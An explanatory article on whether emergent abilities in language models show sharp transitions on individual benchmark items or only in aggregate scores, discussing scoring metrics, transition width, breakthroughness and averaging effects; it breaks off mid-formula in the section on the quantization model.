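# Do individual benchmark items show sharp capability transitions, or do only aggregate scores?

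## What is an emergent ability, and when is the change on a single item sharp?

An emergent ability of a language model is one that small models lack, larger models have, and nobody would have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. The term took on this meaning in 2022, and researchers have since argued over whether the sudden improvements it describes are real changes in the models or products of how people score and plot them.

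A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. People give it other tasks by phrasing them as text to continue. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that begins "The Swahili translation of", which turns translation into next-token prediction. The loss on each token in a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and a probability close to one gives a loss close to zero. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps to lower the average loss over a large body of text. Training compute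 is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). During training, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, and can test each one.

Average loss falls very predictably with scale. A scaling law is an equation that relates this loss to model size, amount of data or compute. It is usually a power law, such as L(N) = (N/c)^α with α negative, so every tenfold increase in the number of parameters N multiplies the loss by the same factor. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes fits that hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations, provided that size, data and compute grow together.

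Users care less about a model's average loss than about whether it can add, translate or write code, and researchers test these abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a collection of items, each usually one question with a known answer. The aggregate score is the mean of the item scores, and it is what published graphs nearly always show. They rarely show per-item curves, which plot the score on one question against model size, compute or training step.

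### The definition of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Most of the literature uses this definition. Wei and colleagues added that, on a graph of performance against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above it.

Their first example is three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 family stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2·10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA family did the same at 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters). On three-digit addition, Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters got under 1% correct, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%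 and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. They call this a sharp capability transition. They see no conflict between it and smooth scaling laws, since one task is a tiny part of everything that a model predicts, and daily weather is harder to forecast than a seasonal average for much the same reason.

The definition combines two claims, which *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) calls sharpness and unpredictability. The paper argues that the choice of score produces most of both. A transition can have one property without the other. One that occupies a narrow range of compute is predictable to anyone who knows where it will fall, and a slow one that starts from zero may still surprise everyone. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, by Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, defends emergence mostly on the grounds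 of unpredictability. It argues that even if finer measurement turned every jump into a slope, nobody could have extrapolated the slope from the flat stretch before it. This is a fair point about forecasting, but it doesn't settle whether any of the transitions were sharp.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) uses "emergent" differently, following the older usage from physics, where emergence means that a new and simpler description of the whole system becomes available. By that standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient, and the evidence has to come from inside the network.

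### The trouble with right-or-wrong marks

GPT-3's 8% and 80% are aggregates over many sums. For a single sum, such as 437 + 285, we can mark the model's most probable answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then plot the mark against model size. If the smallest model fails and the largest succeeds, the mark must jump from 0 to 1 somewhere, because no model can score in between. This is true whether the models learned addition suddenly or gradually over a thousandfold increase in compute. A jump in a threshold score, meaning any score that is either 0 or 1, therefore doesn't show how the change came about. For that, we need an underlying continuous score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.

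*Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) compares emergence to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. Recording only whether the athlete clears the hurdle therefore makes steady progress look like a breakthrough.

### Four choices behind the word "sharp"

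A continuous score removes the forced jump. Whether the resulting curve counts as sharp still depends on the experimenter's choice of score, axis, model spacing, and number of training runs per point.

Whether a change on a single item looks sharp depends partly on the score. Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The log-probability rises in a straight line, by 2.3 at each step, while the probability appears to stay near zero and then rise steeply. A right-or-wrong mark stays at 0 as long as some wrong answer is more probable, and changes to 1 when the right answer overtakes it. Wei defends this mark because it measures what users want: someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. But log-probability is better for judging whether a model changed abruptly,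 because it changes while the answer is still wrong. Wei and colleagues checked this on six tasks from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, and found that in all six the loss improved among small LaMDA models whose accuracy stayed near chance. The improvement was uneven on transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink.

The scale axis may show the number of parameters, the amount of training data, compute or, for checkpoints of a single run, the training step. These measures are not interchangeable. DeepMind's Chinchilla used about as much compute as Gopher but has a quarter of the parameters, so the two models are close together on a compute axis and far apart on a parameter axis. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not,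 although both used more compute than PaLM. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one reason. So a given ability doesn't appear at a single scale, and a curve that combines models from different families mixes scale with everything else that changed between them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) makes the more general complaint that "scale" is plotted as one variable but stands for a very large number of interdependent ones.

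An axis can also be raw or logarithmic. Developers scale models up by multiples, so they usually plot size on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width. On a raw axis, a tenfold increase can fill the plot or shrink to a vertical line at the left edge, depending on the size of the largest model. Wei replotted the arithmetic results on a raw axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, although critics have blamed the logarithmic axis for the sharp jumps in the famous graphs.

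The spacing between models in training compute matters more than either side of the debate tends to stress. In Wei and colleagues' table, the two largest GPT-3 models differ in training compute by a factor of 14, the two largest Gopher models by a factor of 43, and the two largest Chinchilla models by a factor of 66. A transition narrower than one of these gaps can fall entirely between two models, where it will look like a single step. Wei accepts that a model with 1,000,001 parameters is unlikely to do much better than one with 1,000,000, but replies that nobody has families of models with such fine gradations.

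The last choice is whether each point comes from one training run or from the average of many. Most published curves show a single run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models per size that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a run, and found abrupt curves for some seeds and gradual ones for others. Averaging such runs can make abrupt changes look gradual. If an item's score jumps from 0 to 1 in each of 100 runs, with the jumps spread evenly between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, the average rises in a straight line across that range, although none of the models improved gradually. The averaged curve shows how likely a run is to have learned the item by a given training step, not the progress of any one model.

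### Transition width

A number serves better than an adjective here. The transition width of an item is the factor in compute, size or steps over which its score goes from 10% to 90% of its total change. A logistic curve makes a convenient example. Let the probability of a correct answer be

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · log10(C/C0)))

where C is training compute, C0 is the compute at which p reaches one half, and s sets the steepness. For p = 0.9 the exponential must equal 1/9, so s · log10(C/C0) = ln 9 = 2.197. For p = 0.1 the same quantity is −2.197. The distance between the two points is therefore 4.39/s factors of ten. With s = 4.39 it is exactly one factor of ten, and the transition width is 10. With s = 1.5 the width is about 850, and with s = 44 it is 1.26, meaning that 26% more compute takes the item from mostly wrong to mostly right.

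The same item, with s = 4.39, can look like a step or a slope depending on how the measured models are spaced in compute. In a model family with tenfold spacing, where C0 falls midway between two models on the logarithmic axis, the item's successive values are 0.1%, 10%, 90% and 99.9%, which look like a step. In a family that doubles its compute each time and has a model at C0, the values are 7%, 21%, 50%, 79% and 93%, which look like a slope.

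The definition requires a score with a floor and a ceiling, and log-probability has no floor. Far below C0 in this example, log-probability keeps falling by 4.39 for every tenfold cut in compute, so its total change is undefined until one fixes a starting model. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), form a straight line against log compute at every scale. An item can therefore have a narrow transition in probability and no transition in another continuous score, so any claim about width has to specify the score.

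The same arithmetic can be run in reverse to estimate a width from GPT-3's addition scores. Ganguli and colleagues report 8% accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion-parameter model, and Wei and colleagues list their training compute as 2.31·10^22 and 3.14·10^23 FLOPs. A logistic curve through these two points has s of about 3.4 and a width of about 20. Extended downwards, it predicts 0.9% for the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the largest GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters, which agrees with the "less than 1%" reported for models in that range. So a smooth curve spread over a twentyfold range of compute reproduces what Ganguli and colleagues call a hockey-stick graph. A sudden jump somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters would fit equally well, because no GPT-3 model lies in that gap. The aggregate score also doesn't determine the width for any particular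 sum.

### Continuous curves and phase transitions

A continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep, so finding one beneath a jump doesn't show that the jump was an illusion. Whether a change was abrupt depends on its width, meaning the range of compute over which it happens. With s = 440, the logistic curve is still continuous but goes from 10% to 90% on 2.3% more compute. In practice, no developer would train models spaced closely enough in compute to catch it halfway.

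Wei and colleagues also describe emergence as a phase transition, by which they mean a dramatic change in overall behaviour that smaller systems would not have revealed. Physicists use the term more strictly, and Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why no finite system can have a phase transition in their sense. His example is the Ising model, a lattice of atomic magnets, or spins, that each point up or down. The free energy of the lattice, from which its other bulk properties follow, is calculated from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with one term for each arrangement of the spins. Only an infinite sum can produce a true discontinuity. A finite sum of exponentials is smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth too, and nothing derived from it can jump.

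In a finite lattice at low temperature, the magnetisation rises from negative to positive as the magnetic field increases through zero, and the rise is steeper when there are more spins. For one spin the curve is a hyperbolic tangent, tanh(h), which is a shifted and rescaled logistic curve. If N spins always turn together, the curve becomes tanh(N·h), so the range of field over which it rises is proportional to 1/N and reaches zero only at infinite N. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) cautions that the general argument for needing the infinite limit is not a rigorous theorem, and points to attempts at a theory of phase transitions in finite systems.

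Language models are finite, so none has a phase transition in Kadanoff's sense, but their transitions might still narrow as the models grow. Testing this requires two quantities, one to sweep and another to increase without limit. In the Ising model, these are the field and the number of spins. The standard emergence graph varies only model size, which it plots on the horizontal axis. An experimenter could instead sweep training steps and compare the transition's width across model sizes. A transition that kept narrowing as models grew would be the closest analogue to a physical phase transition.

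*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly requires a claim of emergence to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the metric. A candidate qualifies if the finite models approach a limit that has a sharp feature. The book distinguishes three sources of apparent jumps: thresholds in the metric, steep but finite changes of the kind Kadanoff describes, and the formation of a new mechanism inside the network. A curve of scores alone will often fit more than one of these.

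### Breakthroughness and linearity

The best-known attempt to put a number on suddenness comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who assembled BIG-bench. They proposed two measures, which Zhao and colleagues restate as follows. Sort the models by ascending scale and call their scores y1 to yn. Let I be the difference between the highest and the lowest score, with a minus sign if the highest comes before the lowest. Then

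linearity = I / √(mean of (y(i+1) − y(i))²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of (y(i+1) − y(i))²)

Both formulas divide the total improvement by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Linearity bases the typical step on the mean of the squared steps, while breakthroughness uses their median. A single huge step greatly increases the mean but barely changes the median. Five models that score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have a linearity and a breakthroughness of 4. Five that score 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90 have a linearity of 2.1 and a breakthroughness of 89.

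Schaeffer and colleagues call breakthroughness the "emergence score" and warn that it only suggests emergence. They are right to be cautious, because both formulas use compute only to order the models. A rise between two models 66-fold apart therefore counts the same as an equal rise between two models twofold apart. The results also depend on the number of models. Across roughly a thousandfold range of compute, the logistic item with s = 4.39 has a breakthroughness of 10 with four models at tenfold spacing and 21 with eleven models at twofold spacing, even though the curve looks more gradual with more models.

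Breakthroughness also doesn't require a flat stretch before the rise. Scores of 0.01, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90 also give 89, but here the score jumps at the second-smallest model and then levels off, which is close to the opposite of what Wei and colleagues meant by an emergent ability. They sorted the BIG-bench tasks by eye, and two authors agreed on every task labelled emergent, but they admitted that "near-random" is a subjective standard. The two methods sometimes classify the same task differently. Berti and colleagues list identifying chemical elements in the periodic table among the tasks with high breakthroughness, while Wei and colleagues put it under smooth improvement.

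Breakthroughness does not work for a single item marked right or wrong. If the mark changes once in a family of four or more models, most of the changes between neighbouring models are zero. The median change is therefore zero, which makes the score infinite for every item that the models learn. A useful measurement on one item needs a continuous score and the compute used for each point, which together allow a direct estimate of the transition width.

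## How can a scoring rule turn gradual improvement into a jump?

A right-or-wrong mark on one question can only change by jumping, but that alone doesn't explain why the average over a whole benchmark would stay near zero and then rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this can happen without any sudden change in the model if answers are several tokens long and every token must be right.

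### From a falling loss to a late climb

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that, within one family of models, the loss on each token of the correct answer follows the power law (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters and α is negative. The probability of the correct token is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as the models grow. Now let the examiner give one mark if all L tokens of the answer are correct, and nothing otherwise. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of earning the mark is

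exact match ≈ p^L

Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of token changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn the model's output into the right answer. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which is linear in p. The table below shows both scores for a 20-token answer. The last column gives the model size as a multiple of the size in the first row, taking α = −1 for simplicity.

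| Probability per token | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match | Relative model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.12 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.36 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 69 |

Moving from the model in the first row to the one in the second removes eight of the ten expected errors but raises the exact-match score by 12 percentage points. Moving from the third row to the fourth removes less than one expected error but more than doubles the score. Someone who sees only the exact-match column will conclude that the small model can't do the task at all.

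In this model, exact match delays the rise in score without narrowing it. The score goes from 10% to 90% as the total loss on the answer falls from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of 22 that is the same for every answer length L. Lengthening the answer from one token to 20 therefore shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis but doesn't change the transition width, which is a factor of 22 for α = −1 and about 480 for α = −0.5. Long answers look sharper because the shift moves the flat bottom of the curve from models too small for anyone to plot into the range that people test.

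GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% to 80% as training compute rose 14-fold. If all the sums were equally hard, the formula implies that the total loss on an answer fell 11-fold, from 2.53 to 0.22. With four tokens to an answer, the probability of each token would have risen from 0.53 to 0.95. Average loss over ordinary text falls much more slowly. The scoring rule can explain why accuracy starts rising late, but the loss on these particular tokens still has to fall quickly, and a scaling law for average loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

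Schaeffer and colleagues admit that tokens are not really independent and that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". The lack of independence matters less, because when a model samples each token according to its probability, the chance of a complete correct answer is exactly the product of the token probabilities, each taken given the correct tokens before it. Replacing those probabilities with one average is riskier. For example, an answer might have 19 tokens with probability 0.999 and one with probability 0.1, perhaps the digit that depends on a carry. The average is 0.954, and 0.954 to the power 20 is 0.39, but the true chance of a correct answer is 0.098. If the hard token's probability then rose abruptly from 0.1 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy would jump because of that token, not because of the exponent.

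### Too few questions to see small successes

Schaeffer and colleagues call the second cause limited resolution. A model can't score between 0% and 1% on a test of 100 questions, because the smallest score above zero is one correct answer. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on such a test nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the examiner needs about 3,000 questions. At the success rate in the first row of the table, one per million, the examiner needs about three million.

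This makes a low but rising curve look flat. On a graph, zero looks like the absence of an ability, and a series of zeros shows no trend to extrapolate, whereas 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would. An experimenter who can read the model's probabilities doesn't need the extra questions, since multiplying 20 token probabilities of 0.5 gives the one-in-a-million figure from a single question.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

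Schaeffer and colleagues ran the first of their three tests on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples in the prompt, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores showed the familiar late jump for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. As answers lengthened from one digit to five, edit distance worsened roughly in proportion to length and exact match fell roughly geometrically, as the formulas predict.

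They also generated more test questions to measure low success rates. Every model in the family, including the smallest, did better than chance under exact match. This is good evidence for the resolution argument, and it shows that small GPT-3 models had at least a trace of the ability.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker because there are only four models, and most of the improvement falls between the last two, which differ 26-fold in size. Berti and colleagues also point to irregularities in the edit-distance curves. They object that the graphs with more test data use a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. The objection is fair for judging how wide the transition is, but a logarithmic axis is still the right one for showing that the small models scored above zero.

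There is also some doubt about what edit distance measures. Stanford HAI describes exact match as harsh because it scores an answer with one wrong digit as badly as one that is off by a billion digits. But edit distance can make a large error look small. Berti and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 4237 + 5487 with 2724 instead of 9724, which is wrong by 7,000 but only one token away from correct. A model could improve its edit distance by learning how long answers tend to be and how their first digits behave, without learning to carry. Edit distance could therefore improve smoothly even if the ability to carry appeared suddenly.

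### The survey of BIG-bench scores

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-bench. They reasoned that if jumps came from the models, a task that showed a jump under one score should show it under any reasonable score. They computed breakthroughness for each combination of task, score and model family. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scores, at most 5 showed a jump on any task. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, only 4 of the 39 did. Exact string match and multiple choice grade, which marks the model's most probable option right or wrong, accounted for more than 92% of the cases on that list.

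The pattern is striking, but its strength as evidence depends on the cut-off for a jump and on how often each metric is used. Berti and colleagues report that a combination had to reach a breakthroughness of 100 to count. In their example, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% reach only 8.5. If most BIG-bench results use exact match or multiple choice grade, those two metrics would appear most often among the jumps even if the choice of metric did not affect whether a jump appeared. Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be flukes, given about a million combinations to search. Their round figures of 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families give only 88,000 combinations, though that is still enough for flukes to occur.

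Multiple choice also needs a different explanation from arithmetic. Each answer is a single option, so there is no product of many token probabilities to delay the rise in score. The benchmark's average jumps only if the scores on many questions change at about the same scale, and the simple model gets this result by treating every question alike. This is a large gap in the argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues observe in their preprint that jumps appear most often under the multiple choice grade metric.

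They did test multiple choice directly, on tasks where Google's LaMDA models showed a jump. The jumps disappeared when they replaced the grade with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the Brier score can fall without the model learning the task. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always spreads its probability evenly averages 0.75. Moving from the first to the second halves the score, though neither uses any information about which answer is right.

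Du and colleagues then calculate what guessing with equal probability on every option would score on the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. Only the largest LaMDA model beats that baseline, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models could just be them becoming less confidently wrong. A model can still know something and fall short of the baseline. For example, a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, which is worse than guessing evenly. But the small LaMDA models are unlikely to have had such knowledge, because they also scored near chance on the multiple choice grade. Berti and colleagues remove the Swahili proverbs task from the comparison because it showed no jump under the original grade.

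Defenders of emergence have made a similar mistake in the other direction, by treating any score with partial credit as neutral. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU as evidence that jumps still appear under continuous scores. BLEU calculates what share of the runs of one, two, three and four words in a translation also occur in a reference translation, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Schaeffer and colleagues show in their appendix that a perfect three-word translation can score zero, because it contains no run of four words. If each word matches independently with probability p, the four shares are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is p^2.5. This still bends a smooth curve, though far less than p^20 does.

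### Jumps made to order in vision networks

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. According to Stanford HAI, vision researchers hadn't reported emergent abilities because they don't use such harsh scoring rules.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off, the share of reconstructed images rose sharply for certain cut-offs. In a second experiment, transformers (the type of network behind language models) classified handwritten characters in sequences of up to five and got credit only if the whole sequence was right. A third experiment used the same all-or-nothing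 scoring with handwritten digits and an older type of network. In that experiment, the jump looked most convincing when the graph showed only a few model sizes.

These results prove that a scoring rule alone can produce an emergence graph. Whether one did so in GPT-3 or LaMDA has to be determined from the language-model data.

### What the argument establishes

A jump in a threshold score is not evidence of a jump in the underlying performance, whatever the correct explanation of any particular graph. This applies to the mark on a single question and, as the power calculation shows, to averages over a whole benchmark of long answers.

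The argument does not rule out jumps in the underlying probabilities. It assumes a smooth power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues say they use for illustration. If the probability of the correct token rose from 0.1 to 0.9 over a small range of compute, both exact match and edit distance would change sharply. There is some evidence of such jumps. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. They found sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, both as model size grew and as the share of biographies rose. The transitions also appeared in the loss. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training runs fall into two clusters even under a continuous score.

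Schaeffer and colleagues themselves moved towards this narrower claim. In their May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and granted that others might appear abruptly. In both versions, they say they are not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities, a point much of the later discussion has overlooked.

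### When only the whole answer counts

Gradual improvement in a model can still produce a real jump in what people can do with it. A nearly correct program may not run at all, and an early mistake can ruin a long calculation. Wei defends right-or-wrong scoring because such jumps in usefulness are real, and adds that researchers in effect optimise for the benchmark.

Windows on Theory argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to get a whole chain of steps right, and one mistake can make it fail. If a task takes 100 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the model completes the task 37% of the time. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999, it completes the task 90% of the time. The exponent in this calculation is the number of steps in the task, so changing the score does not remove it. The calculation assumes that the model never corrects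 its own mistakes. A model that does will succeed more often at the same error rate per step.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't really dispute this. They list as a limitation of their paper that the best scoring rule depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement works by thresholds. The disagreement is mostly about which question to answer: whether to rely on a model's arithmetic, or whether something inside the model changed suddenly.

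Some critics argue that scoring rules don't explain every jump. Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper did a good job of breaking multistep tasks into their parts, but that discontinuities remain in the literature for one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Wei's examples include BIG-bench tasks on which several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same scale as the main score. As with BLEU, each of these scores needs checking before it counts as evidence.

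Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. For exact match, this is a serious problem for the simple model. p^L rises whenever p does, so a dip means that the probability of the correct answer fell. A dip in multiple-choice accuracy is weaker evidence, because the right option can gain probability while a wrong one gains it faster.

### Smooth scores found afterwards

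Wei also objects that finding a smooth score after seeing a jump doesn't show that anyone could have used that score to predict where the jump would come. He says he has seen no substantial evidence that smooth substitutes can predict exact-match or multiple-choice performance. The early improvement in loss that he and his colleagues reported in 2022 did not let them predict when accuracy would take off. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the jumps may be lucky finds, and the same suspicion applies to a smooth curve found afterwards among about 39 scores.

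A proper forecast would have to fix the continuous score in advance, measure it on small models, extrapolate it to a larger one and convert the result into exact match. The conversion magnifies errors in the extrapolation. Suppose the predicted loss is 0.05 per token, give or take 20%. For a 20-token answer, the predicted exact-match score is between 30% and 45%, which is useful. For a 100-token answer, it is between 0.2% and 1.8%, so the larger model might almost never succeed or might succeed about once in 55 attempts.

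The forecaster also has to know which steps to measure. Windows on Theory notes that we may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved it. The parts are obvious for four-digit addition but may not be for a research problem. If they aren't, there could be a smooth curve beneath the jump that nobody can use to forecast it.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

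Du and colleagues made the most direct attempt to show that a threshold remains when the scoring rule changes. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, a model's average loss on its training text, instead of size or compute. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets. Checkpoints with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever the model's size.

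On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level), C-Eval (a similar test in Chinese), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Another 28 models, each with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

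Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option. The probability of the correct option rose above chance at the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score was already falling before that point, but it dropped below 0.75, the value for blind guessing among four options, only after the loss passed that threshold. So right-or-wrong marking does not explain the flat stretch on these two tests. For the two sets of word problems, they report only exact match. One wrong step can spoil the final number, so the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues could still apply there.

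Xia and colleagues found that models steadily assign more probability to the correct options of BIG-bench questions. Du and colleagues object that the wrong options gain probability too, and that the probabilities of correct and wrong options diverge only late in training. If the probabilities of all four options rise from 0.01 to 0.1, the log-probability of the correct one improves by 2.3, but the model is no better at choosing, because the choice depends on how the options compare. A continuous score can therefore rise smoothly because the model is getting used to the wording of exam answers.

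However, Du and colleagues found that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2, rather than jumping. Their formal definition of an emergent ability sets performance at zero above the threshold and lets it follow any steadily improving function below it, even one that starts gradually. Their finding supports Wei's claim that a flat stretch gives no warning of a later rise, but it doesn't show that the rise happens over a narrow range.

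The data also can't show that the flat stretch is perfectly flat. C-Eval has 1,346 questions in this experiment, so chance alone moves an accuracy of 25% up or down by about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a model's margin over guessing doubles each time the loss falls by 0.05, from half a point at a loss of 2.3 to two points at 2.2 and eight at 2.1. This curve has no threshold, but on C-Eval accuracy would seem to start rising above chance at about 2.2. MMLU is a better test because it has 14,042 questions, so chance moves accuracy by only about 0.4 points, but a small enough early improvement would be undetectable there too.

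The 2.2 threshold applies only to this setup. Du and colleagues say that losses are not comparable between models whose training text differs or is tokenized differently. They also checked the general link between loss and performance on two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but could not check the threshold in either, because the largest Pythia model never gets above chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints are not public. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure computed from the loss, but dramatically different abilities after a change in the data distribution. Every curve that Du and colleagues plot is an average over a whole dataset, so a threshold at 2.2 on MMLU does not show whether performance on any individual question changed at that loss.

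## Can averaging over items hide jumps, and can it create them?

An average over many items can be far smoother than any of them, but it can't be steeper than the steepest one. The proof needs only the definition of a mean. Let s_i(x) be the score on item i at scale x, and let A(x) be the aggregate score over m items. Then

A(x) = (1/m) Σ s_i(x)

A′(x) = (1/m) Σ s_i′(x) ≤ max s_i′(x)

An average score can't rise faster than its fastest-rising item, because its slope is the average of the items' slopes. The same limit applies to the rise in score between any two measured models, so it also covers items marked right or wrong, whose scores have no finite slope where they jump.

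GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between two neighbouring models. This is an average gain of 72 percentage points per problem, so accuracy on at least one problem rose by at least that much. Since no problem can gain more than 100 points, at least 44% of them gained more than 50. Averaging therefore did not produce this jump. If the jump is an artefact, it comes from the scoring of individual problems or from the 14-fold gap in compute between the two models.

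### Two ways an average can still mislead

The rule applies to curves on the same score and the same axis, so it doesn't hold when a cut-off is applied to the total. If the pass mark on an exam is 60%, and the chance of success on every question rises from 59% to 61%, the expected result changes from a fail to a pass. A headline that a model "now passes" an exam can therefore report a jump that doesn't appear in any item.

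Averaging can also produce a flat stretch that no item has. Berti and colleagues describe how performance on questions of different difficulty can follow opposite curves, falling and then rising on some while rising and then falling on others, which makes the average look flat. For example, suppose four models at tenfold spacing answer two questions. Success on one question goes 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, and on the other 80%, 60%, 40%, 60%. The average is 50%, 50%, 50%, 70%, which looks like a plateau followed by a takeoff. The final rise of 20 points is no steeper than the rise on either question, as the rule requires. But someone who saw only the average would have had no warning of it, even though success on the first question improved steadily throughout.

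So averaging can create the unpredictability in Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence without creating the sharpness. It can even narrow the transition, because width is measured relative to the total change. In the example, the average changes entirely within one tenfold step, while the first question takes three steps.

### Items that switch on at different scales

Suppose each item has a compute threshold below which models always fail it and above which they always solve it. The aggregate score at any scale is then the share of items whose thresholds lie below that scale, so the aggregate curve is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. If the thresholds are evenly spread, the curve is a straight line, as it is when evenly spread jumps are averaged over training runs. If the thresholds all fall within the same doubling of compute, the aggregate score rises from 0 to 100%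 within that doubling.

Real items may change gradually. If they all rise along the same curve and differ only in timing, the slope of the aggregate is the distribution of switching points, blurred by the shape of a single item's rise. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) decompose the loss on single tokens this way in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. The variances of the switching points and of a single item's rise add, so if their standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3 factors of ten, the aggregate's is 0.5. A single item's rise therefore can't be more spread out than the aggregate's, but it could be arbitrarily sharp.

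GPT-3's accuracy could therefore have risen gradually on each addition problem, or jumped abruptly on each one at a different point, and the graph of its average score would look the same.

### The quantization model

Training loss is also an average, taken over billions of tokens, and it falls along a smooth power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a law could arise even if a network learns everything in sudden steps.

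They call an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum. One quantum might retrieve a fact, and another might carry out an algorithm. Their model makes three assumptions:

- A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which prediction calls for the quanta follow a power law.

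Number the quanta from the most used to the least. The third assumption says that the k-th quantum helps on a fraction of tokens

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

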